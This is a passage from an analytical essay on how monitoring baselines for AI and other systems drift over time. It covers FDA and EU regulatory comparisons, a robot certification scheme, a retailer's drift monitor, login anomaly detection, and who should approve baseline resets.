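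An old record is useful even when nobody plans to restore the old state. Thurstan and Klein (2016) value historical data in *Changing perceptions* because it shows what an ecosystem could support and how much it naturally varied. An old model's scores can likewise show what error rate the company once achieved, even if it has good reasons to accept a different one now.

### Which version do regulators compare with?

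US and European rules on AI updates each block some chains of comparisons and leave others open.

Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, medical device manufacturers decide whether a change needs a new clearance by comparing the changed device with the version in their most recent clearance and considering the cumulative effect of all changes since then. A company that makes twelve small changes therefore compares the twelfth version with the last one the FDA cleared, not with the eleventh. This is anchored comparison, but the anchor moves with each new clearance. The company can also get that clearance by comparing its device with a different one, so the long chains of predicates described earlier remain possible.

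The FDA calls the advance plans it proposed in 2019 "predetermined change control plans." Under its guidance for AI devices, the manufacturer compares the device after each planned change with the version before any of those changes, and also assesses their combined effect. US law allows only the version cleared before the planned changes to serve as a predicate for a later device, so companies can't build a chain of clearances out of updates made under a plan. The plan's acceptance criteria still determine how much performance a device can lose.

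Developers can use the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its July 2025 version, they have fewer duties, for example on outside testing, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. Developers compare the two models separately for each systemic risk, meaning a severe, large-scale risk from the most capable models. The new model's scores on relevant light-touch tests can be at most negligibly worse, and the developer must not know of any difference that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk.

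The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have passed the Code's full risk assessment. A model that took the shortcut therefore appears unable to serve as the reference for the next shortcut, which rules out the simplest form of creep. But older models can be references without a full assessment, and each new model that passes one can become a new reference. The developer also writes many of the criteria for passing, so an outside reviewer would need to watch those criteria as well as the comparisons.

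### A certified baseline for robots

Most technical proposals for preventing creep have had little testing. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose a system for monitoring robots after certification against what they call a permanent baseline, which is a region of acceptable states rather than a single score. A robot may operate while its distance outside that region stays within an agreed tolerance. Staff can't measure this distance directly, so they have to estimate it from several indirect measures, such as error rates and sensor logs.

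The response depends on whether the system or its environment has changed. If a warehouse robot starts misjudging distances, its permissions shrink automatically. If the robot behaves as before but the warehouse has a new layout, the old baseline no longer applies, and the robot needs recertification under the new conditions. The distinction is sensible, but it gives operators the same motive that worried Klaer. Recertification is less severe than losing permissions, so an operator would much rather blame the warehouse than the robot. Testing an old version in the new conditions would be valuable here too.

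Eide and Holt base the robot's permissions on its worst confirmed performance instead of its average, because a robot that averages 0.85 but once dropped to 0.20 may be more dangerous than one that always scores 0.60. They recognize that the lowest reading ever recorded could come from a faulty sensor. If one reading in 1,000 is falsely low, the chance of at least one false reading in 5,000 is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99 percent, so almost every robot would eventually lose permissions for no good reason. They therefore quarantine a low reading until staff either see it again or establish that the measurement was sound.

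The "permanent" baseline lasts only until the next recertification, when a new baseline replaces it and the old low readings stop counting. But the original logs remain in a form that nobody can edit, and any confirmed failure that led to the reset must become a test in the new certification. For example, if a robot once failed to notice a person behind a door, it has to pass that scenario before anyone accepts the new baseline.

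This should stop a known failure from disappearing in a reset. It does nothing about a gradual loss that never caused a confirmed failure, because Eide and Holt don't require the new baseline to be compared with the first. Fixed minimum scores, which their scheme allows in some fields, would limit that loss. They say that nobody has tested the system on real or simulated data and that they have no calibrated thresholds.

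### A short memory and a slightly longer one

The recommendation monitor at Target, by contrast, has run in production for more than six months. It scores a sample of recommendations from 1 to 10 every four hours. Nesen and colleagues compare each run with the average of the last seven days and warn if the mean score has dropped by 1.5 points or the share of alerts has risen by 15 percentage points. They also compare the seven-day average with a thirty-day average to catch slower decline, and warn at a gap of 1 point or 10 percentage points.

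Both averages keep moving, so the thirty-day average isn't a fixed reference point. If the score falls steadily by *s* points a day, the seven-day average describes conditions about 3.5 days ago and the thirty-day average conditions about 15 days ago. The gap between them is 11.5 × *s*, which reaches the warning level only if the score is falling by more than 0.087 points a day, or about 2.6 points a month. A decline of 1 point a month produces a gap of less than 0.4. At that rate, the mean score could fall from 5.5 to 1.5 in four months without either comparison of mean scores producing a warning. Reviewers would probably notice the rising number of individual alerts first, but the drift detector is supposed to make that unnecessary.

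Nesen and colleagues intend these checks to work alongside a fixed calibration set, which staff rescore periodically. Rescoring can reveal that the AI judge has changed even if the average score in production hasn't. To detect whether the recommendations have got worse, staff would also need a fixed earlier average to compare their scores with. Operators chose the warning levels by judgment, and Nesen and colleagues haven't yet measured how long the checks take to detect a problem or how often they raise false alarms.

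The module also warns about a sudden improvement of 2 points, because faulty data are more likely to be the cause than better recommendations. Eide and Holt are similarly wary of a robot that beats its certified scores, since it may have had easier tasks. Most monitoring rules are triggered only by declines, so an inflated score can easily become the next baseline.

### Keeping suspicious events out of the baseline

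A baseline built from recent data can absorb the problem it should detect. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns each user's normal logins from about the last 14 days. Because an attacker active for two weeks would otherwise become part of the normal pattern, the system excludes flagged logins until someone has examined them. Harmless ones then go back into the baseline, while confirmed attacks stay out permanently and are used to train a classifier.

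As with the simulated hospital monitors described earlier, the exclusion removes only what the detector flags, so the activity of an attacker who stays just below the threshold still enters the baseline.

Another difficulty is that Ghantasala and colleagues set the threshold so that the number of alerts matches what the team can review. If analysts can examine 50 events out of 100,000 a day, the system flags the most unusual 0.05 percent. If the number of attacks doubles, the analysts will still get about 50 alerts a day after the next recalibration. This is a practical way to use limited staff time, but it means that a steady number of alerts is no evidence that the danger is steady.

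In an experiment on login data from Los Alamos, their detector was slightly worse than two simple methods at finding break-ins staged by a security team, scoring 0.73 against 0.76 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. They don't claim that the system detects attacks better than existing ones. The score measures how well the detector works, so it isn't evidence for or against quarantining flagged events.

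### What each safeguard costs

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the new usual rate but leave the limit alone | The record replaces the standard | Repeated alerts, or a blocked release, if the old limit is no longer achievable | Follows from the arithmetic; no field trial |
| Compare with the original and every approved version | Small losses that add up | Storing old versions; blocking an update that is worse on one measure but better overall | Worked in simulations of medical software, but failed when conditions kept changing |
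| Run the old model on current inputs | Blaming the world for a worse model, or the reverse | Fresh correct answers, and computing time | Proposed here by analogy with fisheries |
| Short and long moving averages | Sudden drops and fairly fast declines | Few extra calculations, but slow declines get through | In use at one retailer; accuracy unmeasured |
| Fixed calibration set | An unnoticed change in the judge | Expert labels; the set ages, and developers may train on it | Recommended, with no results reported |
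| Quarantine for flagged events | Attacks or faults becoming normal | Staff time; harmless new behavior stays out until someone reviews it | Specified in detail; benefit not shown separately |
| Confirmed failures added to the next test set | Losing known failures in a reset | A test set that keeps growing | Proposed only |
| Separate response when the environment changes | Punishing a system for a changed world | Repeated certification, and an excuse for operators | Proposed only |

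A small team can't do all of this. The useful combination that takes the least work is probably to write down the acceptable limit separately, keep one earlier version that still runs, and test it alongside each new version. Unlike moving averages and quarantine, these steps directly address slow creep. A team mainly worried about an attacker would reasonably choose differently.

Adding comparisons also creates more false alarms. If each of five independent checks has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent per update. A company that updates monthly would then expect nearly three updates a year with a false alarm. Staff can compensate by requiring stronger evidence before each check raises an alarm, but they will then need more test cases to detect the same loss.

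### Who can refuse a reset?

The team that runs a model usually knows most about why its baseline should move, but it also benefits when the alerts stop. Eide and Holt address this problem in robots by restricting a robot automatically when there is evidence of decline, but requiring a designated oversight body to approve any expansion of its permissions. They argue that the harm from giving a robot too much freedom may be irreversible, whereas an unnecessary restriction can be lifted later. The same reasoning applies to a reset that raises the permitted error rate. However, they don't specify who should sit on such a body or how it would stay independent.

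In fisheries, it is still unclear who should redefine reference points. A workshop report published by the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution lists this, and the stage at which it should happen, among the questions that managers need to settle. ICES has outside experts review its assessments, typically every three to five years, and its reference points still change often. Outside review may improve the reasons for changes without making changes rare, but frequent changes are acceptable if the reasons are good.

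Refusing to move a baseline also has drawbacks. NEFMC notes that managers can be slow to revise reference points because new catch limits may hurt fishing communities, and that multi-stage decisions add delay. In AI monitoring, if a reset is wrongly refused, staff who keep getting false alarms may start ignoring the alerts. Eide and Holt warn that operators who see no way to regain lost permissions have a reason to hide problems.

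A company could limit the delay by requiring outside approval only when the team wants to loosen the acceptable limit or stop comparing with an earlier version. The team could still update its record of usual performance whenever it likes. The reviewer would need to be able to run the earlier version without the team's help. NASA's safety staff couldn't run their own tests, and a reviewer in the same position would have to rely on what the team says.
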